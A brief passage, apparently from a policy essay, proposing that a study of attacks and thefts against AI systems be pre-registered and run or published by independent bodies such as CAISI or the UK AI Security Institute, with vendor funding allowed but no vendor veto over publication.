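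The researchers should publish their plan, the attack budget and what counts as a theft before the study begins. A body with no product to sell, such as CAISI or the UK AI Security Institute, could hold the data and publish the results whatever they were. A vendor could pay for some of the work, as long as it had no power to block publication.
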